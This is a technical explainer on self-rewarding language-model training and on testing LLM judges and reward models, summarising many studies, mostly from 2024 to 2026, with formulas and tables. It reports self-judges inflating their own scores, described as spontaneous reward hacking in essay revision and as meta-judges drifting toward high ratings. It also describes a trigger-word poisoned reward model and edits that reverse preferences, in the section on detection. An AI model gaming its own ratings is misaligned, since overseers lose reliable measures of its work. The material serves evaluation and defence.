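DPO minimises −log σ(m), where the margin m is

m = β[log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))].

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a copy from the start of the round, and β is a constant. The margin measures how far training has shifted the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. The gradient of the loss is

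−β(1 − σ(m)) · (∇log π(y⁺) − ∇log π(y⁻)).

At the start of a round, π equals π_ref, so m is zero and the factor 1 − σ(m) is 0.5 for every pair. How strongly a pair changes the weights then depends only on the last bracket. Wang and colleagues prove that this bracket's size is at most C‖h⁺ − h⁻‖, where h⁺ and h⁻ are the answers' embeddings and C depends on the pair. If the embeddings converge and C does not grow, the gradient vanishes.

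The Bradley–Terry loss has a similar weakness, since Xie and colleagues found that reward models learn less from pairs with similar embeddings.

Wang and colleagues' proof is not fully reliable, because it treats text as continuous. Optimisers such as Adam also rescale gradients, so weak gradients on every pair may make the updates noisier instead of smaller.

### A ninefold fall in the gap

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score the chosen and rejected answers from each round to check whether the two were converging. Over four rounds, the score gap between them shrank ninefold, and the cosine similarity of their embeddings rose.

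GPT-4o-mini stayed the same throughout, so a smaller gap in its ratings means that the pairs of answers had changed. The model's own ratings could not have shown this, because the gap would also shrink on unchanged answers if the model had drifted towards giving everything five points.

The self-judge still picked the pairs, so the gap could have shrunk because it got worse at picking, even if the seven answers to a prompt had not all become alike. Suppose GPT-4o-mini would score four answers 5, 4, 3 and 1 in every round. The gap is 4 if the self-judge correctly picks the best and worst, but averages zero if it picks at random. The rising similarity makes convergence the likelier explanation, but scoring all seven answers with the fixed judge would be a better test.

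Training also did not collapse, though the gradient argument might suggest it would. The model's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark rose from 11.0% after the first round to 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7% after the next three.

### A fixed judge can also lose the distinction

Even if a judge doesn't change, it may become worse at telling a model's correct answers from its wrong ones as those answers change. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) used DPO to train Qwen3 4B on its own verdicts about its answers to GSM8K mathematics problems. A program checked the answers against the correct ones, but training never used the results. Accuracy stayed low because the prompt suppressed written reasoning.

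The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou then gave the answers from before and after training to several judges that were not used in training. For a yes-or-no judge, AUROC is (1 + a − b)/2, where a is the share of correct answers it accepts and b is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Zhou's figures give the following values.

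| Unchanged judge | AUROC before training | AUROC after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, the original model | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.69 | 0.58 |

GPT-4o-mini's gap could therefore be shrinking partly because it has difficulty judging the later answers. A fixed judge doesn't change over time, but someone still has to check its accuracy on the new cases.

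Zhou restored the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones by making it write its own answer before comparing it with the model's. The judge, Qwen3 4B, then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the prompt only told it to recompute the result. In another experiment, the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, and its verdict served as the reward. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the trained model's accuracy hardly changed. The method requires answers that a program can match exactly and a judge that can solve the problems. Qwen3 4B solved 93% of them when it was allowed to reason.

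### Rejected answers from the past, chosen answers from the future

Wang and colleagues kept the two answers in each pair from becoming too similar by changing where the answers came from. The initial model also writes seven answers to each prompt, and the current model rates them. If the lowest-rated one scores below the current model's own worst answer, it becomes the rejected answer. The researchers call this anchored rejection, because the rejected answers no longer improve along with the model.

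Training on these pairs produces a provisional next model, which writes seven more answers. If the best of these scores higher than the current model's best, that answer becomes the chosen answer. The researchers then discard the provisional model and train the current one again on the improved pairs. Each round trains two models, so two rounds take about as much computation as four ordinary ones.

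GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4 Preview's on AlpacaEval 2. The length-corrected figure adjusts for judges' tendency to prefer longer answers.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Rounds | Win rate | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial fine-tuning only | – | 5.96% | 8.73% |
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 4 | 19.69% | 19.92% |
| Old rejected answers | 4 | 29.06% | 25.73% |
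| Old rejected and future chosen answers | 2 | 29.44% | 27.94% |

Old rejected answers account for nearly all of the gain in the raw win rate. The benefit varied between models. The method raised Qwen2.5 7B from 18.1% to 35.9%, but Llama 3.1 70B only from 32.9% to 33.7%. It raised Llama 3.2 3B's win rate from 3.4% to 8.2%, but the length-corrected rate stayed at 3.4%.

### Does an easy comparison teach anything useful?

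A poor answer from an older model is easy to tell from a good current one, so pairing them may restore a large gap in quality without teaching the model much. Suppose the current model writes two fluent answers to a history question, one with the wrong date. Comparing them could teach it to get dates right, while comparing the correct answer with a rambling one from the initial model teaches it not to ramble, which it may already have learned.

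A large margin m makes the factor 1 − σ(m) small, so DPO learns less from a pair once the model has separated it. This contradicts Wang and colleagues' argument that their pairs keep the gradient strong by keeping m large. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measured this separation in GPT-2 Medium, trained repeatedly on 100 pairs. The average gap between the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected answers widened from 11.7 after one pass to 54.0 after 100 passes and 128.6 after 1,000. If β is 0.1, widening a pair's gap by 42 cuts its factor from 0.5 to about 0.014, and widening it by 117 cuts the factor to about 0.00001.

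Easy pairs continue to affect training in the self-rewarding loop because each round makes only one pass over the data and then replaces π_ref with the latest model. This resets the margin to zero, so even a distinction the model has already learned regains its full initial weight. The updates stay strong, but some of them may only push the model further from its old style.

Two results suggest that the old answers do more than enlarge the gap. SPIN, a method used for comparison, also takes the two answers in each pair from different sources, with the dataset's answer as chosen and the current model's as rejected. Neither version of it exceeded a win rate of 7.2%, so a difference in source is evidently not enough. Wang and colleagues' method also slightly improved results on tasks with known answers. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 56.3%, compared with 55.0% for ordinary self-rewarding and 53.0%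 before either method was applied.

However, the comparison didn't control for how far each method moved the model from its starting point, so larger updates could explain part of the gain. The researchers also didn't test whether training on old answers made the model better at ranking two of its current ones, which would be the most direct evidence of a useful distinction.

A finer score is another way to separate close answers. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) rated answers by β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), a continuous score that a DPO-trained model provides without a rating prompt. After two rounds, their Llama 3 8B model had a length-corrected win rate of 27.6%, compared with 21.8% for the same model trained on its own whole-number ratings from 0 to 5. They suspect that the whole numbers were too coarse for good answers. But their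 method also penalised length and mixed in pairs from an existing preference dataset, so the finer score may not explain the whole difference.

### Training the judge as well

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tried to improve the judge along with the answers. Llama 3 8B wrote seven answers to each prompt and rated each answer eleven times. For the answer whose ratings varied most, the same model acted as a "meta-judge", comparing the written judgements in pairs and deciding which was more accurate. The researchers then used DPO to train the model on its best and worst judgements as well as its answers. They trained the judge only in the first two rounds.

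The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, while ordinary self-rewarding with the same length control reached 35.5%. The effect on judging was less lasting. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each judge agreed with GPT-4 or with people, counting a tie as half an agreement. In the first comparison, each judge rated answers written by the original model, and GPT-4 chose the better one from the judge's highest- and lowest-rated answers. In the second, the judges rated answers that people had ranked.

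| Judge | Before the loop | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with GPT-4, meta-rewarding | 61.7 | 60.1 | 61.6 | 63.4 | 64.5 |
| Agreement with GPT-4, self-rewarding | 61.7 | 55.2 | 54.9 | 61.1 | 64.4 |
| Agreement with people, meta-rewarding | 63.2 | 57.7 | 66.6 | 63.4 | 63.0 |
| Agreement with people, self-rewarding | 63.2 | 63.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 | 61.5 |

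Training the judge gave it a lead of almost seven points in agreement with GPT-4 in round 2, but the lead was gone by round 4. Its agreement with people peaked in round 2 and ended slightly below where it started. On a separate set of 170 pairs, the meta-rewarding judge kept a lead of about four points in agreement with GPT-4, though that difference could be due to chance.

The meta-judge's bias toward high scores explains much of the problem. When two judgements gave different scores, it preferred the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Such labels train a judge to give high scores but contain little information about which answers deserve them. The judge's average rating of answers from the original model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of five. Since the original model wrote all these answers, the rise came from the judge and not from better answers.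 However, the judge began to use scores such as 4.75, against its instructions, which preserved some differences among the highest-rated answers.

The researchers instead attribute the later fall in agreement with people to the model learning from its own answers, which had become less like the human-written answers in the test.

### An author and judge with the same history

When the same model writes and rates text, its ratings can become inflated even if it isn't trained on them. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 revised 23 college application essays five times, while another instance of GPT-3.5 scored each draft out of ten and suggested changes. Three people also rated each draft, without seeing the earlier ones.

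The model's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last revision. Both sets of scores kept rising for grammar and punctuation, but human scores for depth, detail and style levelled off after one revision or declined later.

The researchers then gave GPT-3.5 the drafts without the preceding conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the conversation had been interfering with its judgment. The gap between model and human scores was clear when the author and judge were given the same number of earlier drafts, and larger when both were given three instead of one. When one was given three and the other one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both instances to misinterpret the rubric in the same way. GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and people rated its later drafts more highly.

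### How long the loops keep improving

Chen and colleagues (2024) saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later proved that the influence of a poor initial model fades exponentially over the rounds. The reward in that proof is the model's own log-probability for an answer, and the guarantee is only that the model will become confident in its most likely answer, even if that answer is wrong. The proof also assumes that the most likely answer always keeps a minimum lead over the runner-up.

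The clearest recent evidence of a limit comes from *RecurSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), which uses a loop that trains only the judge. Qwen3.5 9B checks answers against a rubric, and an identical copy scores its reasoning from 0 to 4. That score is the only reward, and the copy receives the judge's new weights after every step.

| Measure | Start | About step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
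| Accuracy on hard criteria | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| Accuracy on all criteria, similar prompts | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| Accuracy on HealthBench | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| Correlation with human ratings of summaries | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |

Accuracy on the hard criteria kept rising after the judge had begun to get worse elsewhere. Liu and colleagues chose the stopping point with 100 prompts whose labels people had verified. They tracked

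V = (A + 2(1 − e))/3,

where A is the judge's accuracy and e is the average error of the copy's scores, as a fraction of the scale. The copy's scores were most accurate near step 130. A larger model, with 27 billion parameters, lost little by the end of its run.

Freezing the copy did not help, as accuracy on the hard criteria peaked at only 62.7%. The form of the score mattered too. When the copy answered "yes" or "no", like the judge, the average reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70 but accuracy stayed at 73%, because training had made both the copy and the judge more likely to say "yes".

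In *AudioRSI* (2026), a model that reasons about audio learned from its own critiques, and its accuracy on a held-out benchmark kept improving, with no decline by the end of training. From step 2,000 onwards, the model was more accurate than one trained with a fixed outside judge. Together with Liu and colleagues' result, this is evidence against freezing the judge as a general remedy. *When Models Judge Themselves* (2026) does use a frozen copy of the initial model as a judge, but only to adjust another reward, because using its raw scores as the reward often made training unstable.

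Some loops level off for reasons that have little to do with the judge. *ImProver 2* (2026) trained a model on its own rewritten proofs and found that most of the improvement came in the first two or three rounds. Even proof length, which needs no judge to measure, stopped improving after the third round. The researchers think the model had already learned the most common and useful rewrites.

The choice of training examples can postpone this point. *Better, Faster* (2026) compared ways of training a small model over five rounds on its own solutions to medical questions. The model improved and then declined under two older methods, possibly because it overfitted to easy examples. It improved in every round under a method that collected more hard examples, but by less each time.

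## How to test an evaluator for lost distinctions

A developer can test whether an evaluator still makes a distinction by editing a case and having the evaluator score it again. The score should change if the edit adds an error to a correct answer, for example, but not if it only removes a blank line. A useful test includes both harmful and harmless edits, because an evaluator that gives everything the same score would pass a test with only harmless edits, and one that changes its score after any edit would pass a test with only harmful ones.

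### Measuring both reactions

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) describes a judge by two rates. Invariance, S, is the share of harmless edits after which the judge keeps its verdict. Sensitivity, R, is the share of meaningful edits after which it changes its verdict. The paper proves that any combination of S and R is possible, so R can't be inferred from a high S. A judge that never changes its verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, one that always changes it has S = 0 and R = 1, and one that changes it at random 30% of the time has S = 0.7 and R = 0.3. In all three cases S + R − 1 is zero, because the judge changes its verdict equally often after both kinds of edit. When this value is low, both rates are needed to determine whether the judge reacts to harmless edits, misses meaningful ones, or does both.

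The researchers tested seven judges on whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. Meaningful edits either widened the claim, for instance from one river basin to all basins, or made it more certain, for instance by deleting "may". Harmless edits changed the formatting, tone or word order. Three people decided whether each edit had made the claim stronger. A judge with a stricter cut-off may react less to everything, so the researchers set each judge's cut-off to keep S at or above 0.90.

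S averaged 0.945 and R only 0.319. Even the most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an R of 0.561. The judges reacted to 38% of edits that widened a claim but only 26% of those that made it more certain.

Judges can also fail by responding to changes that should not affect their verdicts. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), LLM judges detected 95–98% of inserted fallacies, but fake citations changed about 30% of their verdicts. Rewriting the better answer in a different emotional tone changed at least 40%.

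### Two toolkits for LLM judges

Two toolkits from 2026 automate such tests. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, which the research institute RAND released in March. The toolkit uses a language model to rewrite a response so that it breaks the rubric, which should reverse the verdict. It also changes the spacing, wording or length, which should leave the verdict unchanged. In transcripts of AI agents, it edits individual steps so that the agent breaks or satisfies the rubric.

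GPT-4o-mini wrote most of the changes, Gemini 3 Pro checked them, and people reviewed the results. The reviewers accepted all the changes to ordinary responses but had to correct 14 of the 16 transcripts that were meant to break the rubric, mainly because of safety restrictions in the model that edited them. The table shows how often each judge gave the expected verdict, averaged over the tests for each benchmark.

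| Judge | Misuse (FORTRESS) | Harmful content (HarmBench) | Essays scored 1–6 (PERSUADE) | Agent transcripts (AgentHarm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.8% | 73.9% | 52.6% | 90.6% |
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 62.3% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Opus 4.5 for agents) | 69.4% | 60.5% | 37.3% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 62.3% | 53.2% | 81.3% |

Claude and Gemini had the same average on agent transcripts but made different mistakes. Claude missed five of the 16 planted violations, while Gemini rejected four of the 16 transcripts that satisfied the rubric. On FORTRESS, the judges recognised only half of the responses rewritten to reverse the verdict.

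Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting changes usually cause more failures than changes to wording or meaning. The essay results are weak evidence for this, because the judges passed only 37.5% of the tests that repeated an essay unchanged, about the same rate as after formatting changes. The samples were also small. With ten cases, a pass rate of 70% has a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

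The second toolkit appeared in September in *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026). It offers 16 kinds of harmless change and seven kinds of harmful change. Together they cover the judge's instructions, the rubric, the user's request and the response. One harmless change reorders the rubric, and one harmful change adds a requirement that the response does not meet. A separate model checks the generated changes and discards those that do not fit their description. The toolkit also has the judge score every unmodified case several times to measure how much its verdicts vary when nothing has changed.

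The next table shows the results for changes generated by the model Kimi K3. The toolkit does not apply harmful changes to comparisons of two responses, because a response can get worse and still be the better of the two.

| Task | Judge | Accuracy | Harmless changes that altered the verdict | Harmful changes detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations scored 1–10 (MT-Bench) | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.0% | 12.2% | 68.9% |
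| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 53.6% | 5.7% | 65.4% |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 49.6% | 2.4% | 53.0% |
| Comparisons of search answers (Search Arena) | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66.1% | 8.1% | – |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 58.0% | 10.5% | – |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 53.3% | 13.8% | – |
| Mathematics, right or wrong (GSM8K) | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.0% | 0.6% | 67.6% |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.0% | 0.7% | 54.9% |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 90.8% | 3.6% | 9.2% |

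Hassell and colleagues conclude that accuracy does not ensure robustness. DeepSeek was the most accurate judge on all three tasks, but on MT-Bench it reacted to harmless changes five times as often as Gemma, the least accurate. High accuracy did not guarantee sensitivity to harmful changes either. Gemma was right on 91% of the mathematics problems but detected only 9% of the harmful changes, although some of them may have left the solution correct.

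Running an evaluator repeatedly on the same input can miss inconsistencies that appear when the input changes. On Search Arena, Gemma's verdict varied in 0.4% of repeated runs but in 13.8% of cases after a harmless change to the input.

In an audit of DeepSeek as a judge on MT-Bench, reordering the rubric lowered one conversation's average score from 9.5 to 2.0. The judge never lowered its score when a response broke a formatting requirement. The audit ignored one-point changes after harmless edits but counted any decrease after a harmful edit as a detection. A judge whose scores vary randomly by a point would therefore do better on both measures than it should.

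### Problems with the tests themselves

A language model that generates the edits can get them wrong. When Hassell and colleagues switched from one generator to another, the detection rate for harmful edits changed by an average of 7.5 percentage points, while the rate of reactions to harmless edits changed by half a point. With DeepSeek as the judge, the detection rate on mathematics was 48.6% with one generator and 67.6% with the other.

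Edits meant to be harmless can be invalid too. Only 96 of the 190 that Chen and colleagues gave their annotators were usable. Many of the first attempts to lengthen a sentence added phrases such as "as is well known", which introduced a claim the evidence did not support. Annotators marked 67% of the edits in one early batch as changing the claim, so a judge that reacted to those edits would have been right. Three revisions of the generator's prompt did not solve the problem, but a program that searched for such phrases cut that share to 11%.

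These tests also cover only the features that someone thought to change. Few people would have tested BLEURT with a hotel review before a translation system learned to produce one. A judge that passes every test may still be consistently wrong, for instance because it misapplies the rubric. Finding such mistakes requires cases with known answers.

### Errors planted in scientific papers

Planting an error in a paper creates a case with a known answer. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 errors into 55 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Each paper still contained the evidence that contradicted its errors, so a careful reviewer could find them. Two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral Large, detected 12.1% of the errors. They detected 22.2% when instructed to compare numbers and claims with the tables and figures.

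The models' scores were as uninformative as GPT-4o's had been in earlier tests. Given only the text, the models gave clearly rejected, borderline and clearly accepted papers average scores between 7.0 and 7.2, while human reviewers gave these groups 3.4, 5.4 and 6.8. When the models also received the figures, they gave higher scores but detected fewer errors.

Newer systems detect far more errors, but how many they detect depends heavily on the model and prompt. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning. Detection rates for twelve systems ranged from about 1% to 81%. The table shows how three models did on the astrophysics papers with a one-sentence prompt and with 978 lines of detailed instructions.

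| Model | One-sentence prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% |

A low detection rate may therefore be due to a prompt that lacks instructions to check carefully, or to missing information. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, is required to read the cited papers. It found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7%.

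Zubeldia and colleagues also had the systems review clean copies, because a reviewer that objected to every sentence would find every planted error. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections to clean copies were clearly false. This rate can rise even when a system makes fewer false objections, if its total number of objections falls faster. With the detailed prompt, GPT-5.5's false objections to machine-learning papers fell from 12 to 9 and its total fell from 131 to 69, so the rate rose from 9% to 13%.

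Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 of them and made 512 comments in total, but Litvak did not check how many of the systems' other comments were justified. Together, the systems caught 93 errors. The seven they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement about whether the researchers had reported every measure. This suggests that tests should remove information as well as alter it.

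Limiting the number of guesses also prevents a reviewer from succeeding by objecting to everything. In *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), each model listed the passages most likely to contain a planted error. GPT-5, the best of five models, included the right passage in its first three guesses for 19.2% of errors and in its first ten for 39.1%.

### A statistical test for reward models

A harmless change can weaken a reward model's preference without reversing it. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, a method first released in December 2025, measure this with the model's confidence in the better response,

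M = σ(r⁺ − r⁻),

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the better and worse responses. For each pair, they subtract the confidence after the change from the confidence before it. The effect size is the average of these differences divided by their standard deviation.

To check whether a fall could be due to chance, they randomly flip the signs of the differences many times. If the change had no systematic effect, positive and negative differences would be equally likely. Suppose confidence falls in all five of five pairs. There are 32 possible combinations of signs, and only the original one gives so large an average fall, so the probability is 1/32, or about 3%. With B random sign flips, of which c give a test statistic at least as large as the original, the estimated probability is

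p = (c + 1)/(B + 1).

A reward model fails if the p-value is below the significance level and the effect size exceeds a tolerance the developer sets. Testing many models with many changes would produce some failures by chance, so the researchers also limit the expected share of false alarms among the failures.

One study applied ten harmless changes to chat examples and tested 26 reward models on the changed examples. Translating the responses significantly lowered the confidence of 22 models, replacing words with synonyms did so for 20, and typing errors in the prompt did so for 11.

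Zang and colleagues then used ten of the reward models to train two policies each, one on ordinary data and one on data with similar changes. The larger a reward model's average weakness, the less often GPT-5 tended to prefer the policy trained on the changed data (rank correlation −0.881). They chose five low-risk and five high-risk reward models, which probably made the correlation stronger than it would be for a random selection.

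This audit covers only harmless changes. A reward model that gives every response the same score has a confidence of 0.5 before and after any change, so it would pass. Developers need to add pairs in which a change makes the better response the worse of the two, and check that the preference reverses.

### Signs inside the evaluator

Measures such as effective rank can show that embeddings have collapsed, but not whether a particular preference is unreliable. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a method for detecting unreliable preferences from activations.

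The researchers first altered pairs of responses until a reward model reversed a correct preference. In some pairs, GPT-4o paraphrased the words that most affected the score. In others, the researchers added a warning to the better response and a reassurance to the worse one. They also tested a poisoned reward model, which reversed its preferences when the prompt contained a trigger word.

They passed the activations for each token through a sparse autoencoder and averaged the resulting features over each response. A small classifier then used the differences between the two responses' features to predict whether the pair had been altered. For paraphrases of responses from a harmlessness dataset, AUROC was 0.98–0.99 across four reward models, compared with 0.54–0.59 for raw activations. For the trigger word, the features raised AUROC from 0.61 to 0.98.

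The features contain only information that was already in each token's activations. Part of their advantage may come from the order of the steps. The autoencoder processed each token before averaging, while the comparison method averaged the raw activations first, which could have hidden the effect of a few unusual words.

The classifier also needs altered examples for training, and these experiments compared altered pairs with unaltered ones. For paraphrases, the classifier may therefore have learned to recognise GPT-4o's wording rather than unreliable preferences. Paraphrases that left the preference unchanged would be a better comparison.

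Correcting the preferences was harder than detecting the changes. The researchers trained a small layer to adjust the score using the same features. It restored 81–100% of the preferences reversed by added warnings and reassurances, but only 21–82% of those reversed by paraphrases. On unaltered pairs, 85–100% of the preferences stayed correct.

### Finding the cause of a falling score gap

During training, the first warning may be that scores for good and bad answers have moved closer together. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) also recommends watching for disagreement between evaluators and for high-scoring answers that independent checks do not support. These signs do not identify the cause.

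*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) describes training a model to generate pictures of people in different clothes. The judge marked 11% of rubric items as failed at the start, 3% around step 40 and 19% by the end. The paper attributes the changes to inconsistent verdicts on pictures of similar quality. But better pictures would also fail fewer items, so the failure rates alone cannot show whether the pictures or the judge's standards changed.

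A developer can separate the possible causes in three steps:

1. Score a fixed, labelled set of pairs again with the current evaluator.
2. Collect fresh pairs of answers from the current policy, have independent raters label the better answer in each, and measure how often the evaluator agrees.
3. Ask the raters how many of the fresh pairs differ meaningfully in quality.

The first step isolates changes in the evaluator by keeping the cases and their human labels the same, so that only the evaluator can change the result (*Who Drifted*, 2026). This check matters even if the developer has changed nothing, because Litvak notes that providers update some models without changing their names.

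The fixed set must also test the distinction that matters. Chen and colleagues found that choosing the shorter response is correct for 59.7% of RewardBench pairs. An evaluator that had lost every distinction except length could still do better than chance on RewardBench by choosing the shorter response.

Fresh pairs are necessary because an evaluator's accuracy on a fixed set can be a poor predictor of how useful it is for training, as it was in the RACE experiments. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench 2 was negatively correlated with how much a reward model improved a policy. Accuracy on prompts close to the training prompts predicted the improvement much better. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) suggests one reason, which is that the effect of a wrong label on the policy depends on the pair. Two evaluators with the same error rate can therefore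 produce different policies if they err on different pairs.

The developer should draw the fresh pairs at random from answers to the same prompt, because pairs selected by the evaluator would reflect its mistakes. The raters should not see the evaluator's scores, and they need to be able to call two answers equally good. The next table shows how to interpret the results, with accuracy measured only on pairs that have a clear winner.

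| Accuracy on the fixed set | Accuracy on fresh pairs | Do the fresh answers differ? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Lower | Yes | The evaluator has changed |
| Unchanged | Lower | Yes | The evaluator is the same but cannot judge the new kinds of answers |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Rarely | The answers have become alike |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Yes | The score scale may have changed, or the original gap may have been a chance result |

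Zhou's mathematics experiment, in which unchanged judges lost much of their accuracy on the trained policy's answers, matches the second row.

Several causes can occur together. If accuracy has fallen on both sets, the developer can score the fresh pairs with an old copy of the evaluator. If the old copy orders them correctly, the change to the evaluator explains the loss. If the old copy also gets them wrong, the new answers contribute to the loss.

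Accuracy on fresh pairs can also fall because the remaining differences are smaller. To check this, the developer can ask raters how large each difference is and compare the evaluator's accuracy on pairs whose differences are similar in size. Measuring the diversity of the text, as RACE does, cannot replace these ratings.

### How many pairs to label

Suppose an evaluator originally orders 80% of fresh pairs correctly and the developer wants to detect a fall to 70%. For two independent samples of equal size, the number of pairs needed in each is approximately

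n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size, z₂ is 0.84. The calculation is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.10² = 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01 ≈ 290.

The developer therefore needs about 290 pairs at the first checkpoint and another 290 at each later one. At five minutes per pair, one rater would need about 24 hours per checkpoint. Detecting a fall from 80% to 60% would take only about 80 pairs per checkpoint, but detecting a fall from 80% to 75% would take about 1,090.

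These figures count only pairs with a clear winner. If raters judge half the pairs to be ties, they must examine about 580 to get 290 usable ones.

The pairs must also be independent. Several pairs from one prompt tend to be easy or hard together, so they provide less information than the same number from different prompts. With m pairs per prompt and a correlation of ρ between their results, the required number of pairs rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Four pairs per prompt with a correlation of 0.2 would raise it from 290 to about 460. Chen and colleagues allowed for a similar problem when estimating their uncertainty by resampling all edits to the same sentence as a group.

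The fixed set takes less work because the same labeled pairs can be reused at every checkpoint. Suppose that after the evaluator changes, 12% of the pairs go from right to wrong and 2% go from wrong to right. Accuracy then falls by ten percentage points, and a paired test needs only about 110 pairs to detect the drop with the same power.

Frequent checks also increase the risk of false alarms. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. A developer can use a stricter level for each test, which requires more pairs. Alternatively, they can use a sequential test like the one in *Who Drifted*, which controls the risk of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period.
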